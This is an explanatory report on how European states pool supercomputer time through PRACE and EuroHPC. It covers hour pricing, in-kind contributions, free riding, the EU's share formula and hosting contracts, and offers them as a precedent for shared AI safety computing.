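# PRACE and EuroHPC: how European states share supercomputer time, and what this suggests for a common AI safety allocation

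## Supercomputer time and the two European schemes that share it

Since 2010, researchers in Europe have competed for time on supercomputers in other countries. The Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) ran the first scheme, and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a body of the European Union (EU), now awards the time. Both have had to settle who pays for a machine and who gets to use it. Their experience is a precedent for the newer idea that states could pool computing power for AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control.

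### How computing time is counted

A supercomputer consists of hundreds or thousands of servers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for them to work together on one calculation. Many current machines do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), chips originally designed to draw images that also suit scientific simulation and AI training. Few projects need a whole machine, so a research team normally gets computing time on part of one, called access time. The common unit is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU in use for one hour. A node-hour is one hour's use of a whole server, and a core-hour is one hour's use of a single core of an ordinary processor.

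A team that runs a program on 64 nodes, each with four GPUs, for ten days without a break uses 64 × 4 × 240 = 61,440 GPU-hours, or 15,360 node-hours. JUPITER, the largest EuroHPC machine, is in Jülich, Germany. It has approximately 24,000 chips that each combine a GPU with an ordinary processor, according to EuroHPC JU's *Two New EuroHPC Systems Join the TOP500* (2026). If every chip ran all year (8,760 hours), JUPITER would deliver about 210 million GPU-hours. A project with one million GPU-hours would occupy the entire machine for about 42 hours.

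An allocation is the amount of access time that one project receives for a fixed period. The team sends its jobs to a queue, the machine's scheduling software starts each job once enough nodes are free, and the centre deducts the hours from the project's account. The centre does not reserve particular chips for the project, and unused hours usually expire at the end of the period. Under PRACE, the period was one year for an ordinary project, with two or three years possible.

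Researchers apply through an access call, an open invitation with one deadline or several cut-off dates. At each cut-off date, the organisers send the applications received so far for review. Calls come in different access modes, which differ in award size, speed and review procedure. PRACE, for example, accepted requests for short test runs at any time and collected them every three months, but held two calls a year for full projects.

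Differences between machines complicate any deal in which countries swap hours of computer time. A newer GPU does more work in an hour than an older one, and a program written for one maker's chips may need changes before it runs well on another's.

### Why a host lets foreigners in

The most obvious reason to share supercomputers is their cost. The TOP500 list, published every June and November, ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations in a test called Linpack. The fastest reach an exaflop, which is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives the top five in November 2026 as one Chinese machine, three American ones and Germany's JUPITER. No other machine on the list reaches an exaflop, so only three countries have a listed machine that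 does. The list is incomplete because it includes only machines whose owners report a result. LineShine, for example, was missing until June 2026, when it entered in first place. Still, no European country other than Germany has a known machine of this class, and Germany did not pay for JUPITER alone.

Supercomputers also age fast. LUMI, in Finland, was the world's third-fastest supercomputer in November 2022, according to Sigma2 (2022), which manages Norway's part in the machine. By June 2026 it was 11th, as LUMI (2026) reported, after four years in the top ten. Its measured speed rose from 309 to 379.7 petaflops over that time, but other machines overtook it. MareNostrum 5, in Barcelona, fell from 11th in November 2024, according to EuroCC's *El Capitan tops the new TOP500 List*, to 16th by June 2026.

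The pace appears to have eased at the very top. The ten leading machines did not change between June and November 2026, and only 27 of the 500 entries were new, which TOP500 (2026) describes as by far the lowest number ever recorded. The speed needed for a place in the top 50 still rose by 12% in the same five months, from 49.85 to 55.81 petaflops, according to the Russian trade outlet ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

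Supercomputers also differ in which programs they suit. Linpack measures arithmetic speed, but many scientific programs spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory. A second test, HPCG, is closer to that kind of work. LineShine reaches 2,198 petaflops on Linpack but 22 on HPCG. LUMI took fifth place on HPCG in November 2025, according to LUMI (2025), well above where its Linpack speed would put it. A country with one large machine will therefore have some researchers whose programs would run better on a neighbour's. PRACE had a separate programme, the Distributed European Computing Initiative, for projects that did not need one of the largest machines but did need a type their own country lacked.

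Together, these points make a reasonable case for exchange. A country that replaces its main machine every several years has one close to the best for a while and a middling one afterwards. If it shares hours while its machine is new and uses its neighbours' hours when theirs are newer, its researchers are better off over the whole cycle. The case is easy to make for a country with no large machine. It is weakest for the country hosting the newest one, which gives up its most valuable hours now for a return that may come years later. That host needs either some trust in the others or payment up front.

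### PRACE since 2010

PRACE began in 2010 as an international non-profit association with its seat in Brussels. Four countries (France, Germany, Italy and Spain) secured funding for the first period, which ran to 2015, and contributed machine time. Switzerland became the fifth host in 2016, when ETH Zurich opened the system at its computing centre, CSCS, to applicants from abroad. PRACE called the top machines, which were open to users from all over Europe, Tier-0, and ordinary national machines Tier-1. Countries that provided Tier-0 machines were called Hosting Members, and the other members were called General Partners.

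PRACE's *Members* describes the association's older form, which allowed one member per country and had 25 members. Most were from the EU, but Israel, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Kingdom also belonged. To join, an organisation needed a letter from a government ministry confirming that it was responsible for providing supercomputing for its country, and the existing members then had to approve it unanimously. Members were typically national computing centres, research councils or universities, so the association brought together the organisations that ran or funded their countries' supercomputers.

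The national centres kept the machines. PRACE warned on its website that the name "PRACE" might refer to the legal association, the partnership of its members, or any one member acting within that partnership. The European Commission funded projects around the machines, providing €125 million of the €132 million that went into PRACE's preparatory and implementation projects between 2010 and 2019.

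PRACE no longer awards supercomputer time, since EuroHPC now runs the calls and the review of applications. It now works mostly on training and advocacy. PRACE hosted the launch of HPCTRAIN, a European traineeship programme in supercomputing, and in September 2026 it announced RItrain-DIGIT, a project to teach computing and AI skills to the staff of research infrastructures. It publishes the *Scientific and Innovation Case*, a statement of what European researchers need from supercomputers, now in its fourth edition. It also gives two awards and runs a mailing list for news of access calls.

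PRACE's membership has changed along with its work. Organisations and private individuals can now join without a letter from a ministry. According to PRACE, the 2026 fee is €15,000 for a large organisation, €3,000 for one with an annual budget under €15 million, and €75 for an individual. Students and job seekers pay nothing. An organisation that pays €50,000 as a "lead member" can bring in up to ten others free. The fees include no contribution of machine time, and an association that admits members on these terms has no obvious way to commit a state's computing hours.

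### EuroHPC since 2018

The main difference between the two schemes is who owns the supercomputers. PRACE was an association to which states lent time on their national machines, while EuroHPC is an EU body that owns or co-owns machines.

The EU set up EuroHPC in 2018 as a joint undertaking, a legal form that the EU treaties provide for research partnerships. *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) repealed the founding regulation and re-established EuroHPC with a wider mission and a term running to the end of 2033. The Council of the European Union has since amended the 2021 regulation twice. The 2024 amendment added AI factories, supercomputing centres with equipment and user support aimed at AI. By June 2026 EuroHPC was overseeing 19 of them, along with 13 associated sites that it calls antennas. The second amendment, Regulation 2026/150 of January 2026, extended the mandate to quantum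 technologies and to AI gigafactories, much larger facilities for which private investors are to provide most of the money.

EuroHPC's members are the EU, the countries that have joined (the Participating States) and associations from industry and research. A country outside the EU can join if it has an association agreement with one of the EU programmes that fund EuroHPC, but the machines have to be in an EU member state. The EU and the Participating States sit on the Governing Board, which makes the funding decisions. Participating States have equal votes on general administration, but only the EU and the states that contribute resources may vote on buying and operating supercomputers.

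EuroHPC invites computing centres to apply to host each new machine. Independent experts evaluate the bids and the Governing Board picks one. The winner, called the hosting entity, houses and runs the machine on behalf of one country or of a hosting consortium, a group of Participating States that share the national part of the costs. EuroHPC is the sole owner of a high-end machine until it has depreciated. It owns only the part of a mid-range machine that matches the EU's share of the purchase price, which it can transfer to the host after five years at the earliest. In both cases, a host that takes over the machine reimburses EuroHPC for any remaining value. The EU's share of the computing hours depends on how much it paid, and the countries in a consortium divide the rest among themselves.

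LUMI is the best-known consortium machine. Ten countries backed it in 2022 and eleven by late 2025. Norway is one of them, and Sigma2 says the country owns part of LUMI, but according to LUMI's own account, EuroHPC is the owner. The descriptions are probably compatible in practice, since consortium members pay for a share of the access time.

This arrangement gives users from other countries a firmer claim to computing time than PRACE did, because a PRACE host could decide at the end of a funding period to offer less time, or none. A EuroHPC host has accepted EU money towards the purchase, so the EU keeps its hours for as long as EuroHPC owns its part of the machine. The drawback is that someone has to raise the money before the machine can be bought.

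### The machines in late 2026

EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists twelve machines procured so far. Eleven are in place, and the twelfth, Alice Recoque, is still to come. The table shows the seven fastest entries from EuroHPC's operational machines on the June 2026 list, with their positions in June and November. MareNostrum 5 appears twice because its GPU and general-purpose parts count as separate systems.

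| Machine | Country | Speed in June 2026 (petaflops) | Rank, June 2026 | Rank, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER (GPU part) | Germany | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| LUMI | Finland | 379.7 | 11 | 11 |
| Leonardo | Italy | 241.2 | 12 | 13 or lower |
| MareNostrum 5 (GPU part) | Spain | 175.3 | 16 | in the top 27 |
| DAEDALUS | Greece | 85.7 | 31 | in the top 50 |
| Arrhenius | Sweden | 66.8 | 42 | in the top 50 |
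| MareNostrum 5 (general-purpose part) | Spain | 40.1 | 61 | in the top 100 |

JUPITER's November rank comes from EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The other ranks follow from the June speeds and the thresholds ServerNews reported. For instance, a new South Korean machine entered in 12th place with 342.6 petaflops, slower than LUMI and faster than Leonardo.

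The five remaining machines are smaller: MeluXina in Luxembourg, Karolina in Czechia, Discoverer in Bulgaria, Deucalion in Portugal and Vega in Slovenia. All five were still on the November list, which required at least 2.857 petaflops. JUPITER is about 350 times as fast as that, so EuroHPC supercomputers differ greatly in the computing power they offer applicants. The spread across countries is partly deliberate. The 2021 regulation calls for an equitable and balanced distribution across the EU and provides for special eligibility conditions when a country that already hosts a machine bids for another.

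EuroHPC also upgrades its existing machines. Leonardo predates the current demand for AI computing, and its upgrade, LISA, adds a section optimised for AI. Its intended uses include developing large language models (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA*, 2025). Italy and the EU shared the cost. LISA opened in Bologna in June (EuroHPC JU, *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA*, 2026) and first appeared on the TOP500 in November. Europe's second exascale machine, Alice Recoque, should arrive in France in 2027.

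## Paying with machine time instead of money

A state can contribute to a shared supercomputing scheme in kind, by providing goods, staff time or computing hours instead of money. The partners agree on what these are worth in euros, so a country that has promised €20 million in kind can keep its promise by providing computing hours valued at that amount. This is often easier for a country that hosts a supercomputer, because its national budget already covers the machine and its ministry does not have to explain why it is sending research money abroad.

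Cash is more flexible because the recipient can spend it on staff, software or a machine somewhere else. Hours on a particular supercomputer help only people whose programs run on it, and unused hours are lost.

Centres can also share time without treating it as a contribution. In a barter, they swap hours, so they need an exchange rate between their machines but no price in euros. In what is loosely called a loan of time, a centre lets outsiders use some of its hours for a while and gets neither the hours back nor any credit towards what it owes.

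### PRACE's first pledge

PRACE relied mainly on in-kind contributions, with some cash. According to PRACE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, France, Germany, Italy and Spain provided resources worth up to €400 million between 2010 and 2015. All members (26 when PRACE wrote the page) paid an annual fee, and many also contributed time on national machines. Researchers who won time paid nothing.

The pledge averages €100 million per host, or €20 million a year each. PRACE describes the total as "up to" €400 million, so that figure is a ceiling. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which made the case for founding EuroHPC, treats the full sum as delivered and describes it as the cost of the computing time. If so, the figure reflects what the hosts spent, which may differ from the market price of the hours or the value of the research.

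### Putting a price on an hour

PRACE's account gives a total but no price per hour. A common way to set one is to divide the total cost of ownership (the purchase price plus the running costs over the machine's life) by the hours the machine can deliver.

Suppose a hypothetical machine with 5,000 nodes costs €100 million to buy and €12 million a year to run for five years, or €160 million in total. If the nodes are available to users 85% of the time, it delivers 5,000 nodes × 8,760 hours a year × 5 years × 0.85, or about 186 million node-hours. Each node-hour costs about €0.86, so a host that offers 30 million node-hours has contributed the equivalent of about €26 million.

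Other methods give very different values. A host might count only the running costs, on the grounds that it would have bought the machine anyway. The price then falls to €0.32, and the same offer is worth less than €10 million. Using commercial cloud prices might give a much higher figure. Running cost is a fair measure if the hours would otherwise have gone unused, but full cost is fairer if the host's own researchers would have used them.

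When the pledge is in euros, as PRACE's was, the price per node-hour determines how much machine time the host must provide. At €0.86, a host that owes €26 million has to provide 30 million node-hours. If its partners accept a price of €1.72, it has to provide only 15 million, and researchers in the pool have half as much time to compete for. Too low a price hurts the host. At €0.43, it would have to provide 60 million node-hours, almost a third of the machine's lifetime output, and its government might well prefer to send cash or leave.

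Supercomputers age so fast that an hour in a machine's fifth year is worth much less than an hour in its first, yet both have the same price in the example. A host could keep the early hours and meet its pledge with the late ones. Partners can prevent this by requiring a fixed amount of time every year, or by pricing the work a machine does instead of the hours it runs.

### The free-rider problem

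Researchers from more than twenty countries could win time on the four hosts' machines. This creates a free-rider problem. When people can use something without helping to supply it, each has a reason to leave the supplying to others, and there may be too little of it. In textbook cases such as street lighting, one person's use leaves no less for the next. But an hour of computing time that goes to a team in Portugal is no longer available to a team in Germany, so a host gives up more by sharing.

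Suppose four hosts each put 10 million hours into a pool. Researchers from each host country win 20% of the pool, and the remaining 20% goes to countries that don't host a machine. Each host therefore gets back 8 million of the 10 million hours it gave. A host that quietly kept its own 10 million would still win 20% of the remaining 30 million and end up with 16 million hours. If all four did this, there would be no pool and each would have its original 10 million.

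Hosts as a group lose hours by pooling, because part of what they contribute goes to others. They need some other gain to make it worthwhile, which could be access to a type of machine they lack, awards larger than a national centre would give to one team, or prestige. Hosts may also think that the best science should get the time, wherever it comes from.

The countries that did not host don't deserve all the blame, since some of what looked like free riding probably happened because they had no way to pay for a share of a machine. They paid the fee, and many offered national machines. The Commission also reported that countries unable to afford a leading machine were prepared to invest jointly in return for access. But PRACE had no arrangement for joint purchases, so a country with €5 million to spare could not buy a small part of a large machine.

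### How PRACE 2 changed the terms

On 3 March 2017, PRACE's members ratified new terms for its second phase, PRACE 2, which covered 2017 to 2020. *PRACE2*, an announcement by the Italian computing centre CINECA, describes a funding model in which both the Hosting Members and the General Partners contribute. Only researchers from countries that signed up could lead an application for Tier-0 time, but projects could invite scientists from other countries to take part.

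The standard remedy for free riding is to restrict a benefit to those who contribute, and PRACE applied it mildly. A country outside the programme could still benefit through its scientists' collaborations. A larger contribution did not entitle a country to more hours, because reviewers still judged applications on scientific excellence alone.

The five hosts offered time on seven machines with a combined peak speed of more than 62 petaflops, and planned to increase the supply to 75 million node-hours a year. Switzerland's machine, Piz Daint, accounted for about 20 of the 62 petaflops. Those speeds are for whole machines, so they do not show how many hours each host set aside for PRACE.

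The General Partners' contributions are harder to value. PRACE states that all partners contributed, in cash or in kind, to managing the infrastructure and delivering its services. Under PRACE 2, these services included peer review, training and new High-Level Support Teams, specialists who helped users adapt their programs to the largest machines. Neither PRACE's description nor CINECA's gives a figure for the General Partners' contributions, so it is unclear how close they came to the value of the hours their researchers won.

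Of the 25 members on PRACE's list, 20 took part: the five hosts and 15 General Partners. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Israel, Luxembourg and Turkey did not. Lack of interest in supercomputing probably doesn't explain the absence of Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg, which all now host EuroHPC machines. EuroHPC offered them a machine at home and EU money towards it, whereas PRACE 2 offered a chance to compete for time on machines abroad.

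When Switzerland decided to become the fifth host, Thomas Schulthess, the director of its national centre, CSCS, expected hosting to bring a higher international profile and said it would "institutionalise our researchers' access to other leading computing architectures" (CSCS, 2017). The exchange made technical sense because Piz Daint combined GPUs with ordinary processors, and CSCS was the only PRACE centre with a scalable system of that type.

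CSCS also gave up some control by hosting. Projects in its CHRONOS programme for large computations had applied to the centre directly, but now had to go through PRACE. Researchers from General Partner countries could also apply for Tier-0 time, so Switzerland could presumably have kept its access without hosting. The higher profile was probably one reason to host.

### Swapping time on national machines

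Free riding is easier to limit when every participant has something to offer. PRACE members exchanged time on their Tier-1 machines through the Distributed European Computing Initiative. This was closer to barter than the Tier-0 scheme was, because a country could supply hours on one kind of machine and use hours on another.

Barter avoids the argument over euros, but the partners still need to compare machines. If a test program takes two hours on a node in country A and three hours on a node in country B, one node-hour in A is worth 1.5 in B. Country A could then trade 2 million of its node-hours for 3 million of B's. A different program might run equally fast on both machines, and the fair rate would then be one to one. Partners can average the results over several programs, but the resulting rate will be only roughly fair.

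An exchange of this kind suits countries with machines of similar quality but different designs. It doesn't help a country that has no machine time to trade. It also cannot produce a machine larger than any participant would have bought alone, and by 2018 the Commission wanted such a machine.

### The Commission's case against voluntary pooling

The Commission called PRACE an effective tool for providing computing time. Its main criticism was that each centre designed and bought its own machines, largely for national users, and had no incentive to coordinate with the others. Several countries bought top machines around 2012, but too little new investment followed. By 2016 and 2017 those machines were out of date and researchers were short of computing time.

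The spending figures in the impact assessment fit this account. EU spending on large supercomputers rose from €112 million in 2009 to €658 million in 2012, then fell to €362 million in 2014. The EU had four of the world's ten fastest machines in 2012 and none in 2017. PRACE could distribute whatever time the hosts offered, but it could not make a host buy a machine earlier or choose a design that other countries needed.

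The Commission had tried to encourage joint purchases but found the Tier-0 countries hesitant, partly, it said, because they might have to accept European technology they considered uncompetitive. In 2016 it launched a first call with the PRACE hosts in which EU research funds covered 35% of the costs. In return, the participating countries agreed to give access to the machines, and EuroHPC later built its whole system on this kind of deal.

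The Commission's comparison with the United States is less convincing. PRACE held two calls a year and never awarded time to more than 60 projects in a call. In fiscal year 2016, a US Department of Energy computing programme awarded 921 projects to European organisations. The Commission concluded that Europeans got more support from the American facilities than from PRACE. The project counts don't establish this, because PRACE's calls were for large projects, and a few dozen very large awards can use more computing time than hundreds of small ones. The Commission also cited a study by the market researcher IDC, which found that demand at leading national centres in Europe, the United States and Japan typically exceeded supply by a factor of two to three, so shortages were common even in places that did not depend on voluntary pooling.

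PRACE could reply that supply was already recovering. Ten months before the Commission's proposal, CINECA announced that PRACE's 14th call offered three times as much computing time as earlier ones. Erik Lindahl, the chair of PRACE's scientific steering committee, said that the members had invested substantial effort and resources. The increase is a fair answer to the charge that Europe's pool was too small. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about planning, because a supply that triples between calls still depends on when individual countries replace their machines. A researcher with a good project would have had much worse odds in a year when little time was available.

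The Commission had an interest in the outcome, since it was proposing a body in which it would represent the EU. Its internal quality-control panel, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave a draft of the assessment a positive opinion with reservations in October 2017. According to the annexes to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), the board wanted more use of lessons from earlier projects and a better account of what different stakeholders thought. The Commission then rewrote much of the draft.

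The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation* (2018) described EuroHPC as building on PRACE, which it was expected to rely on for access to computing capacity. EuroHPC later took over the access calls as well.

### How EuroHPC values contributions

The valuation of in-kind contributions matters more in EuroHPC than it did in PRACE because the states have to match the EU's money. Since January 2026 the EU's contribution has been up to €4.12 billion, on condition that the Participating States together contribute at least as much. Any in-kind contribution that EuroHPC accepts reduces the cash the states have to provide by the same amount.

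In the 2021 regulation, the Council of the European Union valued an in-kind contribution at the eligible costs a member incurs in carrying out EuroHPC's activities, minus anything that EuroHPC, the Participating States or other EU sources pay towards them. For a state that hosts a machine owned by EuroHPC, the relevant costs are those of operating it. If the host spends €12 million on electricity, staff and maintenance in a year and EuroHPC pays €5 million of that, the state's in-kind contribution is €7 million, however many hours the machine delivers.

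This method avoids arguments about the price of an hour of machine time, but it rewards spending. If electricity prices rise and EuroHPC's payment stays the same, the state's recorded contribution rises too, although users get no more computing. A centre that saves power gets less credit. Separate rules divide the hours, with each side's share based on what it paid.

States report the value of their contributions by 31 January each year. The organisations concerned calculate their costs according to their usual accounting practices and the applicable national and international standards. An independent external auditor or the state's own audit authority then certifies the figures. If the certification leaves doubts, EuroHPC may check the valuation method, and audit it if the doubts persist.

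Each hosting centre must also have a certified audit procedure covering its operating costs and the time users receive, and must send EuroHPC an annual report on how that time is used. The Council recommended that centres keep a high-end EuroHPC machine functionally separate from their national systems, and physically separate as far as possible. With a shared electricity meter, for instance, a centre could easily charge some of its national machine's power to the European one.

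EuroHPC can also enforce these obligations. A member that fails to make its promised financial contribution loses its vote until it pays, and the Commission may reduce, suspend or end the EU's funding if members contribute too little or too late.

### Lending hours without credit

A state can also give EuroHPC computing time beyond what it owes. EuroHPC has accepted such time on national machines since its founding, but has never counted it as a contribution. *Council Regulation (EU) 2018/1488* (2018) let a state offer time on a national supercomputer if it offered at least 20% of the machine's time, the machine reached 0.4 petaflops, and EuroHPC had not helped pay for it. The 20% minimum ruled out token offers. On a 1,000-node machine, 20% is about 1.75 million node-hours a year.

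The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added more ways to lend and again gave no credit for them.

| Rule | Time that a state may lend | Terms | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Time on national machines of at least 0.4 petaflops | At least 20% of the machine's time | Users admitted under EuroHPC's access rules |
| 2026 | Time on new national facilities | An agreed amount | The same users as for the EU's own hours |
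| 2026 | The state's own hours on EuroHPC supercomputers, AI factories or AI gigafactories | An agreed share for an agreed period | Mainly start-ups and small and medium-sized companies |
| 2026 | Additional time for open frontier AI models | Voluntary | Projects that win an EU-wide competition |

The new national facilities can also receive the EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal. A state can request it for an advanced AI, supercomputing or quantum facility that it has paid for with EU recovery money, regional funds or another funding programme. The facility has to perform at least as well as "any of the established EuroHPC supercomputers". Taken literally, this could mean matching the slowest of them, a far lower bar than matching JUPITER. EuroHPC then connects the facility to its own network but does not help finance it.

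The Council did not explain why lent time earns no credit. For hours on a EuroHPC machine, the likely reason is that credit would count the same money twice. A state's payments towards the machine have already counted as its contribution, and it received the hours in return.

That reasoning does not apply to a national machine that EuroHPC did not help fund. The concern there is probably that states would meet their obligations with machines they were going to buy anyway, leaving EuroHPC with less money for new ones. That is reasonable, but a partial credit would have limited the shortfall. If a state could count lent hours at running cost, the 30 million node-hours in the earlier example would earn it a credit of almost €10 million instead of nothing.

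With no credit on offer, states have little incentive to lend time. A state receives the Seal for its facility's performance, whether or not it lends any time. Lending also does not entitle it to hours on anyone else's machine. Its own start-ups might win some of the time it lends, but it could guarantee them that time by giving it to them directly.

A state has some reason to lend hours that would otherwise go unused. A new machine may have spare capacity while users are still moving their programs to it, and lending that capacity costs little more than the electricity. The risk is also low, because the state agrees in advance how much it will lend and for how long. Some governments may also want goodwill or, like Switzerland in 2017, visibility. But if demand at the leading centres still exceeds supply by close to the factor IDC reported, few of them will have much time to spare. Such lending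 will probably be small and temporary, so EuroHPC could not plan a regular access call around it.

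## How the hours are divided between the EU, the host and its partners

Lent time adds a little to the hours that the EU and the states have paid for. When they buy a supercomputer together, each side gets a share of its access time. EuroHPC awards the EU's part, known as the Union share, through its access calls.

### The formula

The rule is in Article 17 of the 2021 regulation. For a high-end machine, the Council of the European Union made the Union share directly proportional to the EU's contribution to the total cost of ownership, counted until EuroHPC hands over, sells or scraps the machine:

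Union share = (EU money for the purchase + EU money for running costs) ÷ (purchase price + running costs)

The EU may pay up to half of each cost, so its share of the hours cannot exceed 50%. For a mid-range machine, both limits are 35%. The host country or hosting consortium gets the remaining time, and the members of a consortium agree how to divide it. The 50% limit also applies to quantum computers. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024) extended it to AI-optimised supercomputers, which are designed mainly for training large AI models.

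Suppose a high-end machine has 10,000 GPUs that run for 90% of the year. It yields 10,000 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 78.84 million GPU-hours a year. If the EU pays half of all the costs, its share is 39.42 million. Three partners pay 60%, 30% and 10% of the rest and agree to divide the remaining hours in the same proportions.

Now suppose the machine costs €200 million to buy and €100 million to run over its life, and the EU pays half the purchase price but a third of the running costs. It contributes €100 million + €33.3 million = €133.3 million of the €300 million total, so its share falls to 44.4%.

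| Party | Million GPU-hours a year if the EU pays half of everything | Million GPU-hours a year if the EU pays 44.4% |
|---|---|---|
| EU | 39.42 | 35.04 |
| Partner A (60% of the rest) | 23.65 | 26.28 |
| Partner B (30% of the rest) | 11.83 | 13.14 |
| Partner C (10% of the rest) | 3.94 | 4.38 |

In both cases everyone pays the same price per hour. The machine delivers 394.2 million GPU-hours over five years for €300 million, or about €0.76 per GPU-hour. A party that pays less gets fewer hours, so the free riding seen in PRACE cannot arise between the payers.

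The Council used a different basis for industrial-grade machines, which EuroHPC buys together with private companies, mainly for use by industry. The EU pays up to 35% of the purchase price and the companies pay everything else, but the EU's share of the hours depends only on its share of the purchase price. If such a machine costs €100 million to buy and €50 million to run, the EU can pay €35 million, which is 23% of the total cost, and receive 35% of the hours. The companies therefore pay part of the cost of the EU's hours.

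Costs can also change after the partners have agreed on the shares. Suppose the EU promises €150 million towards the €300 million machine, and higher electricity prices then add €40 million to the machine's running costs. If the EU pays no more, it covers 44.1% of the total instead of 50%. Article 17 has no procedure for recalculating the share, so the partners would have to settle this in their contract.

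When a machine is upgraded, the EU keeps its original percentage of the existing capacity, and its share of the added hours depends on what it pays towards the upgrade. In 2021 the Council limited that payment to 35% of the upgrade's cost, even on machines where the EU had paid half. Since 2024 the EU has paid the same percentage as it did for the original machine. If an upgrade adds 20 million GPU-hours to the example, a 50% payment gives the EU 10 million of them and keeps its overall share at half. Under the old limit it would have received 7 million, and its overall share would have fallen to 47%.

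### Why a share of hours differs from a quota

A share under Article 17 works much like a property right. Its holder decides who uses the hours, and nobody else can claim them for a better project. A national quota would instead guarantee researchers from a particular country a certain part of the time that EuroHPC awards. The formula contains no such guarantee, although the Governing Board monitors how much of the Union share goes to each country.

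Partner C in the example can give its 3.94 million hours to its own researchers, even if none of them would win a European competition. The same researchers can also apply for the EU's 39.42 million hours. If they win 2 million, they will use 5.94 million in total, about 50% more than their country paid for. They win the extra hours in competition with applicants from elsewhere, and the other partners keep all the hours they bought.

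The right to hours is also separate from ownership of the hardware. EuroHPC owns the whole of a high-end machine even if the EU paid for only 44.4% of it, but the partners control the other 55.6% of the hours. The EU may sell up to 20% of its share of each machine's hours to commercial users at market prices, and EuroHPC puts the income towards its own operating costs.

Each party's share is a percentage of the hours the machine delivers, so no one is guaranteed a fixed number. If breakdowns cut running time from 90% to 80% of the year, the total falls to 70.08 million GPU-hours. The EU loses 4.38 million and partner C 0.44 million.

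Consortium members can divide their hours in different proportions from their costs. A host that provides the building and accepts most of the legal risk might ask for 65% of the consortium's hours after paying 60% of its costs. The others might well agree, since the alternative is to build their own site. Members would then pay different prices per hour, but the Union's share would not change.

### LUMI and machines with a single host

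LUMI, in Finland, is a good test of the arrangement because so many countries have paid for it. EuroHPC bought it under the 2018 regulation, with the same 50% limit for the EU. The EU provided about half of the roughly €200 million budget, Finland about a quarter and the other members the remaining quarter.

LUMI has nearly 12,000 GPUs. If they run for 90% of the year, they deliver about 94 million GPU-hours. The EU's half is 47 million. If the other half is divided in proportion to payment, Finland gets about 23.5 million and the other members together get the same amount. Every €1 million contributed buys about 470,000 GPU-hours a year for as long as the machine runs.

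For a small country, this solves the problem that PRACE could not. A government that spends €5 million gets about 2.35 million GPU-hours a year on LUMI. The same money would have built a machine only about one-fortieth of LUMI's size. A team from that country could also use several hundred of LUMI's nodes at once, as long as the country had not used up its total hours.

JUPITER has a single host country, Germany. At the same 90% rate, its roughly 24,000 chips would deliver about 189 million GPU-hours a year. If the EU paid the full 50%, each side would get about 95 million. Germany does not have to negotiate with other governments over its half and can plan national research programmes around a large, predictable supply, but it has to provide all the non-EU funding itself. Researchers from other countries can use JUPITER only through the Union share or whatever Germany chooses to offer them.

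A consortium can also be useful for a mid-range machine such as DAEDALUS, for which Greece leads a consortium with Cyprus, North Macedonia and Montenegro. The EU's share is limited to 35%, so the four countries have to cover at least 65% of the costs, and they get at least 65% of the hours. North Macedonia and Montenegro could not have hosted the machine because they are outside the EU, but they can still own time on it.

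### The hosting agreement

EuroHPC signs a contract with the chosen computing centre before it starts buying the machine. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a draft for the machine in Greece, is a useful guide to such contracts, although the signed version may differ.

The draft requires the host to keep auditable records of all use of the machine and to report regularly to EuroHPC on how much time each side has used. The annual audit report is due by 31 March, two months later than under the 2021 regulation. EuroHPC can inspect the site with seven days' notice, and the European Commission, the EU's anti-fraud office and the European Court of Auditors can carry out their own checks.

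Without these records, a host could favour its own users without openly breaking the formula. It might report the correct number of hours but give the EU's projects the slow periods, or let their jobs wait longer in the queue. The draft therefore requires the same quality of service for all users. An attached service level agreement lists what the host must do, and separate performance indicators let EuroHPC measure the results. The host also may not give EuroHPC less favourable terms than any other user receives.

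Each side runs its own allocation process. EuroHPC's Governing Board decides who may use the Union share, and EuroHPC gives the host at least 15 working days' notice of any changes. The host country decides how to award its own share. EuroHPC contributes to the running costs according to the hours it receives, up to an agreed ceiling. The states pay any costs above that ceiling.

If the host breaks its obligations, EuroHPC first sends a formal notice and allows ten days for a reply, followed by a reminder and another ten days. For serious or repeated delays it can then claim damages according to a formula:

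Damages = 0.20 × cost of a computational hour × length of the breach in hours

The damages depend heavily on what counts as a "computational hour", which the parties define in a separate grant agreement. In the earlier example of a machine that costs €160 million over five years, an hour of the whole machine costs about €3,650, so a breach lasting 100 hours would cost the host about €73,000. If the term meant one hour on a single node, at €0.86, the damages would be about €17, too little to deter a breach. Even at the whole-machine rate, the host would reach the annual maximum of €1 million after about 57 days.

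EuroHPC has stronger remedies than this formula. It can reduce its payments, sue for larger losses, and end the contract if the host doesn't correct a serious breach within 60 days. The host's liability is normally capped at the supercomputer's remaining value, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The draft writes off the purchase price evenly over five years, so the cap for a €100 million machine would fall to €40 million after three years.

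Only the host is liable to EuroHPC, even when several countries have paid for the machine, so it has good reason to ask its partners for extra hours or a contribution to its insurance. But the host is not responsible for hardware failures it did not cause. If one occurs, the EU and the partners lose hours, and the host owes them no compensation.

The Council required an arbitration clause for disputes. Under the EU treaties, such a clause gives jurisdiction to the Court of Justice of the European Union rather than an arbitrator. The Court applies mainly EU law and uses the host country's law to fill any gaps. A partner country that lent time to PRACE had no comparable claim to time in return that it could enforce in court.

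### Hosting again and joining late

A country selected to host a high-end or mid-range EuroHPC machine has to wait at least five years after its selection before it can bid for a new one. Part of that time passes while the centre prepares the site and installs the machine. For example, a country selected in mid-2022 whose machine opened in 2025 could bid again in mid-2027. For quantum computers, the wait is two years.

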